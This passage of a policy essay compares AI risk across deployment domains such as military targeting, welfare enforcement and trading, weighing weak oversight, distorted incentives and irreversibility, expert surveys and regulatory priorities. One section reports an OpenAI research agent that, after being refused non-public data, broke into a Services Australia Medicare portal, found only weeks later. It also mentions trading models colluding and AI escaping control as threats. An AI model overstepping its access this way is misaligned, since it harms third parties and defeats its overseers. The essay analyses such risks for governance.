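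Collusion would weaken oversight most, because it need not cause the sudden price moves that trigger a trading halt. For unintended orders, the risk from weak oversight is low (high confidence), because exchanges and brokers have several automatic ways to stop them. The risk from incentives is medium (medium confidence), because a firm pays for its own losses but not for a crash that its trading worsens. The risk from irreversibility is low (medium confidence), because money can make up for most losses, although people would lose jobs and homes if a crash led to a recession.

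### Military targeting and welfare enforcement

When AI recommends targets, the plausible error is a wrong or outdated label that leads to a strike. Weak oversight rates high, with medium confidence, because officers described twenty-second reviews for Lavender and the old record passed every check before the strike in Minab. Confidence is only medium because the Israeli army disputes the officers' account and no military has published its approval logs. Irreversibility rates high, with high confidence.

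The rating for incentives is less certain. Commanders gain from striking quickly, while the people in a wrongly chosen building suffer the harm, which supports a high rating. But a wrongful strike wastes a weapon, angers allies and may end the commander's career. Confidence is low because nobody has shown how often officers face consequences for such errors.

In welfare enforcement, AI or simpler software decides who owes money or has committed fraud, and an error is a false accusation. Weak oversight rates high, with high confidence, because Robodebt and MiDAS both continued for years after people started complaining. Incentives also rate high, because the agencies counted false debts as savings or income, but with medium confidence, since an agency without savings targets might behave differently. Irreversibility rates medium, with medium confidence, because governments refunded much of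 the money but could not undo years of fear and poverty.

| Setting and task | Weak oversight | Distorted incentives | Irreversible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command: interpreting missile warnings | Medium (low confidence) | Low (medium) | High (high) |
| AI developers: agents using unreleased models | Medium (medium) | Medium (medium) | Medium (low) |
| Securities trading: sending orders | Low (high) | Medium (medium) | Low (medium) |
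| Military targeting: recommending targets | High (medium) | High (low) | High (high) |
| Welfare enforcement: accusing people of debt or fraud | High (high) | High (medium) | Medium (medium) |

### How the arithmetic changes the order

To rank the domains, somebody has to combine the three ratings. Suppose low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3.

| Domain | Multiplied | Added | Worst condition |
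|---|---|---|---|
| Military targeting | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| Welfare enforcement | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| AI developers | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Nuclear command | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Securities trading | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Multiplying the ratings puts AI developers ahead of nuclear command, while adding them makes the two equal. Ranking domains by their worst condition moves nuclear command up to joint first place with targeting and welfare, and AI developers down to level with trading. With three conditions on this scale, multiplying never reverses an order that adding gives, but it can break ties in favour of the domain with more even ratings.

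The choice of numbers matters at least as much. If low counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2, multiplying gives nuclear command a score of zero, the same as trading. That is absurd, because leaders' fear of dying does not make a false warning harmless. If the ratings instead count as 1, 10 and 100, multiplying gives the same order as adding 1, 2 and 3, so nuclear command and AI developers tie again. The same ratings can therefore put nuclear command anywhere from joint first to joint last.

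The loss formula gives some support for multiplying the ratings, but they are ranks, not measured amounts. Judging each domain by its worst condition avoids inventing ratios between the ranks, but leaves out everything else about the domain. Targeting, which is bad in all three respects, therefore gets the same rating as nuclear command, which is bad in one.

No method can recover information that the ratings leave out. A wrongful strike on one house and a nuclear war both rate high for irreversibility, although the war could kill millions of times as many people. Adding a fourth level for catastrophes would help, but someone would still have to decide how much worse that level is than the third.

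### Ratings that people would dispute

Informed people would probably disagree most about how to rate AI developers. Someone who thinks an AI could permanently escape human control would rate irreversibility high, as Stix and colleagues' concern about AI research suggests. That would raise the product of the ratings from 8 to 12, putting AI developers clearly ahead of nuclear command when the ratings are multiplied or added, and tied for first when domains are ranked by their worst condition. Someone who judges only by the incidents of 2026 could defend a low rating, since most of the known damage was repairable. Better incident reports would not settle the dispute, because it is partly about which error to trace.

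The low rating for incentives in nuclear command is also debatable. A leader would suffer from a mistaken launch, but the officials and contractors who decide which software to install might gain from delivering it early and never face a false alarm. Rivalry could also push each side to shorten its warning time. Raising this rating to medium would double the product to 12 and increase the sum to 7, which would put nuclear command alone in third place.

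A military lawyer might rate incentives medium for targeting, pointing to investigations and courts martial. Targeting would then tie with welfare enforcement, with a product of 18 and a sum of 8. The mothers of two young men told the Robodebt royal commission that false debts had contributed to their sons' suicides. Someone who gives such deaths more weight than the typical refunded debt would rate welfare enforcement high on irreversibility, which would raise its product to 27 and tie it with targeting's original score. If both changes were right, welfare enforcement would rank above military targeting by either sum or product.

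The ranking of securities trading is harder to change. Even if the risk of a recession raised irreversibility to medium, its score would be only 4 and it would still rank last. It would reach the developers' score of 8 only if oversight were also rated medium, for example because supervisors had found that AI models were colluding undetected.

Several people could independently rate each domain from the same documents before discussing their ratings. If their ratings still differed after they agreed on which error to trace, the government would know which records to demand first. These would be disciplinary records for targeting, and the software's contracts and test results for nuclear warning.

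## Serious harms outside the domains the test selects

Disciplinary records and test results could settle some of the disputed ratings, but the test would still be incomplete. It traces one error through one setting, so it gives little information about how many people use a system or where an AI agent might go next. It also doesn't account for how well people would have done the same work without AI, or whether organisations are adopting AI in the dangerous domains.

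### Small harms to a billion people

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and its wrong answers waste an hour of each user's time every year. Nobody suffers serious harm, so the chatbot would score low on the test's measure of irreversibility. Suppose another AI system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people, or 100 expected deaths a year. If each victim would have lived another 50 years, or about 438,000 hours, the expected loss is about 44 million hours a year. The chatbot's users lose a billion hours, more than 20 times as much. The two losses would be equal if each user lost a little over two and a half minutes a year.

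Some people reject adding up small losses in this way because they think one death is worse than an hour lost by each of 438,000 people, none of whom loses anything comparable to a life. But a tiny average harm can also hide severe harm to a few people. *ChatGPT Health rolls out in Australia*, in The Medical Republic, quotes an OpenAI figure that 40 million people ask ChatGPT about their health each day. If each has one conversation and one conversation in ten million leads to a death, about 1,460 people die each year. Good answers may prevent many more deaths than that, but tracing a single error couldn't show whether they do.

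A company can correct a chatbot's fault once for every user, but somebody has to notice the fault first. A user who loses an hour has little reason to complain, just as most of the false debts under Robodebt were too small to justify hiring a lawyer. Harm that is small for each person can therefore weaken the oversight meant to correct it.

Accumulated harm might also become irreversible. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent AI with a badly chosen goal seizes the world's resources. An accumulative one builds from smaller disruptions, which weaken institutions over the years until one more shock causes a collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but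 the total may change the climate irreversibly.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Years of AI-driven manipulation, insecure household devices, surveillance and unemployment have left societies fragile. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Healthier societies might have recovered, but in these, already unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

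The danger comes from harm that reduces the ability to repair harm. Suppose AI does 14 units of damage to public institutions each year and society can repair 12. The backlog after five years is 10. But suppose each unit of backlog also reduces the yearly capacity for repair by half a unit, for example because courts with long delays lose their best staff. The backlog then grows to 2, 5, 9.5, about 16 and about 26 over the same five years. Wasted hours do not accumulate in this way, because losing one hour does not make the next harder to get back.

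If governments cut the yearly damage to 10 after the first year, the backlog disappears within two years. If they make the same cut after the second year, the backlog keeps growing. After the fifth year, society can no longer repair any damage, so even stopping all new damage would not reduce the backlog. In this example, the easiest chance to act passes in the second year, when the backlog is still small.

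These numbers are invented, and Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment that she wants researchers to test with simulations. She answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. But most of the economies and supply chains that the pandemic disrupted recovered, so it also gives some support to the objection. Another objection is that nobody can predict how so many small disruptions will interact. Kasirzadeh treats this complexity as a reason to monitor them, but anyone monitoring them needs to know which threshold matters, and she leaves how to set one to other research.

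She argues that decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI, like that of nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks call for many bodies that each watch a sector and share what they find. A government that rates one domain at a time could miss a backlog that several domains create together. It could look for such a backlog by measuring whether institutions are taking longer to recover from similar shocks.

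### An agent that left its domain

The test also assumes that an AI system stays within the setting where it is used. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the episode from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models.

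OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Services Australia 29 days later, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

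Someone applying the test to this agent in May would probably have classed its task as desk research on health spending and traced the effects of an error such as a wrong figure in a table. That domain would have rated low on all three conditions. AI developers' agents rate higher only because break-ins like this one have made the danger obvious.

This is an argument for regulating companies and their models as well as particular uses. Services Australia had not chosen to use the agent, so no assessment of its own AI systems would have covered the risk. OpenAI controlled what the agent could reach and held the records of its runs. A rule that binds OpenAI applies wherever its agents operate, and it is easier for a regulator to supervise a few developers than every organisation with a website.

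Australia's government has chosen this approach. In November it announced a dedicated AI regulator and compulsory breach reporting, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that the regulator could impose large penalties on companies that report incidents late or refuse independent checks of their models. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider reforming the criminal law. One suggestion is a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

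The reporting rule could discourage companies from looking for breaches if it punishes only late reports. OpenAI knew of the breach because it had searched its own records, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. The law therefore also needs to require companies to search, with penalties for breaches that a reasonable search would have found. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing the models.

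Regulating uses still has advantages. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, and one reason is that the agent had entered a statistics portal. The same behaviour in a hospital's prescription system could kill patients. A rule for models that was strict enough for the hospital would have to be just as strict everywhere else. Rules for AI companies would also not have covered Robodebt, which needed no AI model.

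Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. The Medicare breach is a difficult case for that view because it happened during training and evaluation. They could reply that OpenAI had in effect deployed the agent by letting it act on the open internet. Even so, a law that applies only once a product goes on sale would not yet have applied when the breach happened.

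The two kinds of rule can be combined, with developers responsible for where their agents can go and the organisations that use AI responsible for what it does in their own settings. Apollo Research's proposed limits on agents' tools and permissions would fit this division. The test could also rate an agent by the most dangerous place it can reach instead of the place where somebody deployed it. But an agent with open internet access can reach almost anything, so nearly all such agents would get the same high rating. The test could then distinguish between agents only if somebody had restricted their access.

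### Compared with what?

A system that makes dangerous mistakes may still be safer than the people it replaces. In October 2026 *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that the company presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). MAI-DxO has several AI "doctors" that each propose a diagnosis, then debate and check one another's proposals. In the study, the system and a group of physicians worked through simulated cases, asking for information and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis.

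MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians with textbooks and online references scored 36%, and those without them scored 22%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. A cheaper version of the system scored 81% on the hard cases.

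If the emergency results held in a real hospital with 10,000 patients a year, the AI would make 2,000 wrong diagnoses and physicians would make 5,300. Each year the hospital delayed using the AI would therefore lead to 3,300 additional wrong diagnoses. Even if only a tenth of the AI's advantage survived outside the simulation, there would be 330 more each year. If one in 100 of those were fatal, the delay would cause about three deaths a year.

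The comparison favours the AI in one respect, because the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals normally give such hard cases to specialists or teams (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, citing TechCrunch). This matters less for the typical emergency cases, which generalists do see. The study also measured diagnoses, not whether patients recovered. Recovery does not depend only on the diagnosis, because some diseases cannot be treated and a wrong diagnosis may do no harm if the treatment is the same.

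An earlier study in *Science* found a smaller gap, with an OpenAI model right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, notes that diagnostic error is a major source of harm to patients, but recommends using such models only as a second opinion until researchers have tested them on new patients.

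Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that language models were very accurate at final diagnoses but worse at listing the possible diseases earlier on, as HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports. A doctor uses that list to decide what to test for, so a disease missing from it may go undetected. MAI-DxO's debate between several AI doctors might reduce this risk, since one may suggest a disease the others missed.

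Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate when Epic tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that a doctor suspected an infection. That does not help a doctor who does not yet suspect one.

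Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO while physicians evaluate them independently. If the physicians decide on treatment without seeing the AI's answer, the hospital can learn how often the system is wrong without exposing patients to its errors. Waiting for that result has option value that waiting without a study would not have.

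Choosing the right comparison is harder when AI changes how much an organisation does. Suppose human planners pick the wrong target 0.5% of the time and an AI does so 0.2% of the time. In 1,000 strikes, the planners would hit five wrong targets and the AI two. But if the AI lets the military strike 5,000 targets in the time the planners needed for 1,000, it would hit ten wrong targets, twice as many as the planners in the same time, despite its lower error rate. Whether this counts against the AI depends on whether the extra strikes were worth making, which can't be judged from error rates.

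AI might also improve on human discretion by leaving records. A welfare officer who distrusts an applicant's accent may write down only "insufficient evidence". In Microsoft's simulation, by contrast, the researchers could see every piece of evidence that the AI had asked for. An auditor can also give a model the same application twice, with only the name changed, and compare the answers. This is harder to do with a human officer, who would remember the first application.

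The Medicare breach is evidence of both this advantage and its limits. OpenAI could find an intrusion weeks later because it had kept records of its agents' runs, and few organisations could keep such records of their employees' thoughts or conversations. But the records did not stop the agent, and Services Australia did not know the records existed until OpenAI emailed it. People also cannot reliably tell from a log why a model did what it did. Records would improve most on human discretion where an outsider has the right to read them and the affected person can still get a remedy, so even a perfect log may protect nobody under military secrecy.

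An agency could test the idea by planting the same errors in two offices, one where officers decide alone and one where an AI recommends decisions and logs its steps. If auditors found no more of the planted errors in the second office than in the first, the logs would be of little use.

### Does adoption slow down where errors kill?

If organisations are slow to adopt AI where errors are severe, advanced AI may seldom be used where all three conditions hold, and most of the danger would be hypothetical. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slow. They distinguish progress in AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products, which requires people to change their habits and organisations to change their structure. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign them around production lines.

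They expect adoption to be slowest where errors have serious consequences. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as estimating whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. They argue that this is in large part because complex models are hard to test under every condition that might arise. Developers of self-driving cars faced the same constraint and needed more than two decades to improve them through cautious stages of real driving. Regulation also slows adoption, and the essay cites American supervision of medical devices and the EU's AI Act.

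The list is weaker evidence that people are safe. Many of those old techniques are used for decisions with serious consequences, and according to the essay, such uses have proliferated. Automation can therefore spread quickly even when advanced models are adopted slowly, and a system as crude as Robodebt's can do great harm.

Medicine partly fits the essay's prediction. AI models had answered medical questions well for years, but by October 2026 the most accurate system in Microsoft's study had still not been through a hospital trial. However, 40 million people ask ChatGPT about their health each day, and they can do so without a medical regulator's permission or a clinic adopting the chatbot. Medicare also launched WISeR in six states after one contractor had warned that its software was unfinished. And the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, so one of the regulatory limits the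 essay relies on is not yet fully in effect.

The essay is right that a large number of users can be misleading. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Forty million health conversations may likewise include many about vitamins and few that change a treatment. A better measure of adoption would be how often people act on the answers without seeing a doctor.

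Military use of AI is harder to reconcile with a general speed limit on adoption. The US military used Maven, with Claude built in, to help plan about 1,000 strikes on the first day of the Iran war, and few tasks have more severe consequences. Less than two months earlier, the military's leaders had announced a strategy to speed up adoption and remove barriers. It remains unclear how much each target depended on AI, so the military may have used it widely but relied on it little. Even so, this is not the cautious testing that the essay describes. Nuclear command looks closer to the essay's prediction, since the Pentagon seems to be giving nuclear uses a low priority.

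In these cases, adoption is slow where somebody outside the organisation can refuse permission, as with medical devices, or where those in charge would suffer from an error themselves, as with nuclear weapons. It is faster where the organisation approves its own systems and other people bear the harm. The speed of adoption therefore seems to depend more on oversight and incentives than on the severity of the consequences. If this pattern holds beyond these few cases, slow adoption results from the same conditions that make AI safer, and is unlikely where those conditions are missing.

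Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation as well as caution. They say that governments can and must regulate new dangerous uses as they arise, and give the example of the trading curbs that followed the flash crash of 2010. Waiting for the first accident works when people can recover from it. Share prices recovered within minutes, but if a military waits for its first accident before adding a check, that accident may kill a school full of children.

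### What would defeat the claim

The fact that small harms add up refutes the claim only if the claim is that the most dangerous domains also do the most harm in total. A rare use that is dangerous each time can do less total harm than a nearly harmless use that is universal. But if researchers found that accumulated harm was already reducing society's capacity for repair, governments would have reason to deal with it before some domains that meet all three conditions. Because of agents like the one in the Medicare breach, the claim must also be limited to systems that someone has confined to a known setting.

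The claim that weak oversight, distorted incentives and irreversible consequences make AI especially dangerous would fail if people did as much harm as AI under the same conditions. The danger would then come from the conditions, and removing AI would not reduce the harm. Testing this requires outcomes from real work, including those of the extra actions that AI makes possible, and the diagnosis studies do not yet provide them. If AI were adopted slowly, the claim could still be true but would have little practical use. The strikes on Iran are already strong evidence against relying on slow adoption.

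## Deciding which domains to govern first

A government with limited money and staff will prevent more harm if it starts where extra effort achieves the most. That is not always the most dangerous domain, because some dangers are hard to reduce.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI causes a yearly loss of 1,000 in military targeting and 200 in welfare enforcement. A measure costing 10 would remove 2% of the loss in targeting and save 20. Another measure costing 10 would remove 40% of the loss in welfare and save 80. The government should pay for the welfare measure first, even though targeting is five times as dangerous. It can compare any two measures in the same way:

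harm prevented per unit of cost = loss × share removed ÷ cost

Some official advice differs from this rule. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes ISO 31000, an international risk management standard, as advising organisations to spend in proportion to expected harm. In the example, targeting would then get five sixths of the budget, although each unit spent there prevents only a quarter as much harm.

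The order can change as the work proceeds. After the welfare measure, a loss of 120 remains in welfare. If the next welfare measure costs 10 and removes 10% of that loss, it saves 12. This is less than the 20 available in targeting, so the government should turn to targeting next.

The loss should also exclude anything that victims will get back. If the 200 consisted of false debts and the government would refund 90% of them anyway, the lasting loss would be 20, and the welfare measure would save only 8. Targeting would then come first from the start, because deaths are permanent and its loss would not shrink in the same way.

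### A survey of 272 experts

For most domains nobody has measured the loss, so governments often rely on expert opinion. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks and published the results in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see the others' answers and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

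For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Level 1 is negligible. Level 3, "substantial", includes 1 to 99 casualties, and level 4, "severe", includes up to a million deaths. Level 5, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody added new safeguards. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

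The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk. They rated information (including publishing, telecommunications and data processing), finance and national security as the most vulnerable.

The experts judged AI users and the wider public to be the most exposed to harm, with typical ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5. But they gave the public only 2 or 3 for responsibility, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. This gap is consistent with distorted incentives but does not prove them, even though the people who could prevent the harm suffer less of it. Saeri and colleagues note the same gap in aviation and medicine, where liability and enforced standards give manufacturers reasons to be careful. The experts also rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, since lawsuits and lost reputation can hurt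 them.

### What such ratings can show

Ratings like these are most useful for showing where informed people agree. When the typical rating for a group's vulnerability was "extremely", the experts met the survey's standard for consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% when it was "moderately". A government can therefore trust the highest ratings more than the order of the sectors in the middle. The experts agreed much less about what matters most. Only 27% put weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular answer, among their top three concerns.

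The average severity scores are harder to use, because the levels are ranks, not amounts. An average of 3 could mean that there will certainly be no more than 99 casualties, or that there is a 50% chance of no serious harm and a 50% chance of more than a million deaths. Dangerous AI capabilities and racing between AI developers or states both averaged 3.49, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe at about 22% for capabilities and 17% for racing.

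The probabilities may also be too high. The experts were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, so a 10% chance in the survey could correspond to a forecast of 1%.

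A sector's vulnerability is also different from the danger its AI poses to other people. A military is vulnerable if an enemy can use AI to attack its networks, but knowing that doesn't help much in judging the risk the military's own AI poses to a school near one of its targets. One sector can also include several deployment domains. National security includes both the military archive and the targeting system, and no single rating can describe both.

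Applying the priority rule also requires knowing what share of the loss a measure would remove, and the survey provides only limited evidence of this. With pragmatic safeguards, the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for racing (from about 17% to 7%) and by less than half for dangerous capabilities (from about 22% to 12%). But the experts may each have imagined different safeguards, and nobody asked them which would work or what they would cost.

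### What 684 federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) compared the experts' ratings with the attention each sector gets from the US government. The comparison used 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, executive orders and bills that Congress had not passed. A language model had classified the documents by sector and risk.

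| Sector | Documents that mention it | Share of those with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 (61%) | 68% |
| Public administration | 392 (57%) | 69% |
| Scientific services | 392 (57%) | 41% |
| Information | 310 (45%) | 45% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 (25%) | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 (14%) | 39% |
| Accommodation, food and other services | 33 (5%) | 6% |

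For each sector and risk, they calculated what they call attention divergence:

attention divergence = (v − 1)/4 − the sector's share of documents

Here v is the experts' median rating of the sector's vulnerability to the risk. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 converts the 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale. Among documents that mention the risk, the share is the proportion that also mention the sector.

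The experts rated finance 5 for its vulnerability to fraud and scams, and 20% of the documents on that risk mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. National security has the same rating for false information, but the share is 44%, so the divergence is 0.56. Across all 24 risks, finance has the largest overall divergence of any sector. Finance and health care still have the largest gaps when the score also accounts for how detailed the documents are.

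These figures depend on the model having classified the documents correctly. The research team compared the model with human reviewers on only six documents. A table in an appendix also swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks. This is probably just a mistake in the table, but if the model used the swapped definitions, the 20% figure describes the wrong documents.

### Attention is not protection

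A document can mention a sector without protecting anyone in it. The study gives a bill that never passed the same weight as a major executive order. It also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. For example, the rule the SEC enforced against Knight Capital applies whether a person or a model sends the orders. Securities trading had the lowest ratings of the five domains examined earlier, yet it belongs to the sector with the largest divergence. The omitted general rules probably explain much of this contrast.

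The formula also subtracts a share of documents from a rating, although the two are different kinds of quantity. For a sector with a rating of 5, the divergence reaches zero only if every document about the risk mentions that sector, but a law on hospital chatbots has no need to discuss banks or the army. Hung and colleagues accept this limitation and use the scores only to rank sectors for further investigation.

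Another problem is how they combine the 24 results for each sector. They square each divergence, average the squares and take the square root. Suppose a sector has a rating of 4 for one risk and a 25% share of the documents. The divergence is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If it has a rating of 2 for another risk and a 75% share, the divergence is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Both squares are 0.25, so too much attention raises the score as much as neglect does. This probably makes little difference for finance, which gets a small share of documents on every kind of risk. It could exaggerate the gap for public administration, which more than half of the documents mention in every area of risk. Counting negative divergences as zero would solve the problem.

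National security has the most documents of any sector, and 68% of them describe measures in detail. But the study did not test whether anyone follows these measures. It also did not include secret documents, so the real rules could be stricter than the public ones. Congress's 2024 provision on nuclear weapons adds to the coverage but sets no procedure, and the Pentagon's office for responsible AI was still short of staff in February 2026. Heavy coverage shows that officials and legislators consider the subject important, but learning whether oversight works would require counting the errors it catches.

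### What happens to uses rated low

Once a government has ranked its domains, it must decide what to do about those at the bottom. Many regulators of pollution, food and banks have long faced this decision because they concentrate staff and inspections on the largest risks, an approach called risk-based regulation. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, studied how environmental regulators in the United Kingdom and Ireland treat the sites they rate as low risk, such as dry cleaners and septic tanks.

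In practice, the regulators gave low risks low priority. With some exceptions, they used the same tools as elsewhere, such as inspections and audits, but less often or less thoroughly. That saves money as long as the risk rating remains correct. But a factory may switch to a more dangerous chemical, or its managers may become careless, perhaps because inspectors come less often. Small risks can also add up, as when thousands of farms each release a little waste into the same river.

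Black and Baldwin separate sites that could never do much harm from those that are safe only because of good controls. The distinction applies well to AI. Using AI to transcribe an archive is harmless in itself, but using it to trade securities is low risk only because exchanges and brokers can halt trading automatically. A regulator that relaxed those controls because trading was rated low risk would remove the reason for that rating.

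The ratings also affect how regulators behave. Divisions of an agency may exaggerate their risks to get more staff, and an agency may label only as many risks "high" as it has the resources to handle. In *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2016) add that choosing which risks matter is unavoidably political, and that a regulator's theories, resources and reputation influence the choice. Before the financial crisis, for example, bank regulators believed that checking the soundness of each bank was enough, and they missed the danger from the connections between banks.

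Some evidence favours leaving low-risk sites alone. Black and Baldwin cite studies in which longer gaps between inspections had little or no effect on how well firms followed the rules. AI may be different because a software update can change a system overnight, whereas a septic tank changes slowly.

A regulator can guard against outdated risk ratings by inspecting a small random sample of the uses it has rated low risk. Suppose it has given that rating to 10,000 uses of AI and inspects 200 of them at random each year. If 1% of the 10,000 have become dangerous, it should expect to find two, and it has an 87% chance of finding at least one. It would still miss most of the dangerous uses, but finding even one would show that its ratings were out of date.

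### Choosing a remedy

A second paper by Black and Baldwin, also called *When risk-based regulation aims low*, recommends choosing regulatory tools based on the nature of the risk and the organisation responsible for it. For AI, regulators would need to ask whether the organisation would correct an error it knew about, and whether it could do so before the harm was complete.

If people would correct an error but do not notice it in time, the government should repair oversight. The Minab school strike at least partly fits this description, and the reviewers would not have learned from more ethics training that the building was a school.

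If people know about errors and don't fix them, better information will achieve little, and the government should change incentives. Australian ministers and officials heard complaints about Robodebt for years. Another report on its error rate might have had no effect unless they also stood to lose something by ignoring it.

Some organisations correct their errors, but only after the victims have suffered a permanent loss. In these cases it helps most to make the action reversible, for example by continuing a tenant's benefit until a tribunal has heard the appeal. If the action can't be made reversible, the remaining options are to require a check before it is taken or to forbid using AI for it.

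The loss formula can help the government choose among possible remedies. In the earlier example with 20 errors a year, slow detection and no repair, the yearly loss was 2,000. Halving the number of errors, halving the detection time or making half of the harm repairable would each save 1,000, so the government should begin with whichever costs least. But if most of the harm were immediate and permanent, halving the errors would save far more than the other two remedies.

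Some remedies also depend on others. A fine for wrongful refusals has no effect if nobody discovers the refusals, so oversight has to come first. In a domain with both weak oversight and distorted incentives, an inspector with access to the records may be worth paying for even if inspections alone change nothing, because every later penalty will depend on them.

### Why reform is hardest where scrutiny is weakest

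Secrecy makes the worst domains look less urgent than they are. If outsiders can see only 5% of a loss of 1,000, they will estimate it at 50, and a domain with a visible loss of 200 will appear four times as dangerous. A government that sets priorities from public incident reports will therefore tend to neglect domains where incidents stay secret.

Secrecy also deprives reformers of allies. People wrongly told they owed money under Robodebt could compare letters, go to tribunals and vote against the government, but the families of children killed in Minab cannot vote in American elections or demand the log of who reviewed the target. The officials who could open the records may be the ones they would embarrass. The rules that require checks on civilian AI, such as the EU's AI Act and the American memorandum on high-impact AI, exempt national security.

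A single order can change a military organisation quickly, which is an advantage for reformers. A defence secretary could immediately require a second analyst for every AI-assisted report. But the next secretary could cancel the requirement just as quickly, so lasting reform usually needs a law.

When a measure removes only a small share of the loss in a domain, that may be a reason to change the first step instead of giving up on the domain. Suppose a law costing 20 gave security-cleared inspectors access to targeting records, and the measure that now removes 2% of the loss could then remove 20%. The law and the measure together would cost 30 and save 200, or about 6.7 per unit of cost. That is close to the 8 per unit available in welfare enforcement and more than three times what the measure saves per unit without access to the records. Opening the records can therefore be worth funding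 even if it prevents no harm by itself.

### When to forbid a use

A ban gives up all the benefits of a use to avoid all its harm. Suppose AI targeting brings a benefit of 300 and causes a loss of 1,000 each year. A ban that everyone obeyed would produce a net gain of 700. A repair costing 10 would be better only if it removed more than 71% of the loss. If half of the use continued in secret, the ban would produce a net gain of 350, and a repair would be better if it removed more than 36% of the loss.

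The best argument for a ban is that it does not depend on tired or hurried people noticing errors. A ban can also be easier to enforce than a standard of care. An inspector with access can check whether software can fire a weapon without human approval, but cannot easily tell whether an officer who approved a strike in 20 seconds thought about it. And if a ban covers every competitor, complying puts no company or commander at a disadvantage. Stix and colleagues would not accept any safeguards as sufficient for AI in direct control of nuclear weapons, and almost any plausible benefit of such control is small compared with the harm from one mistaken launch.

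Opponents reply that bans also lead to deaths when AI would have made fewer mistakes than people. States may not trust their rivals to obey, and verifying software is difficult. A narrow ban is also easy to satisfy without making anyone safer. A law that forbids weapons that select and attack targets without a human would not cover Lavender, and a military could comply by keeping its system and adding an officer who approves everything.

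A ban is therefore most defensible where errors are permanent, no available check would catch enough of them, and inspectors can observe what the law forbids. The ban can be temporary. Ending it on a set date, as Acemoglu and Lensman propose for some sectors, preserves the option to adopt the system later, as long as somebody uses the time to test whether it has become safe enough.

### Developers' limits on military use

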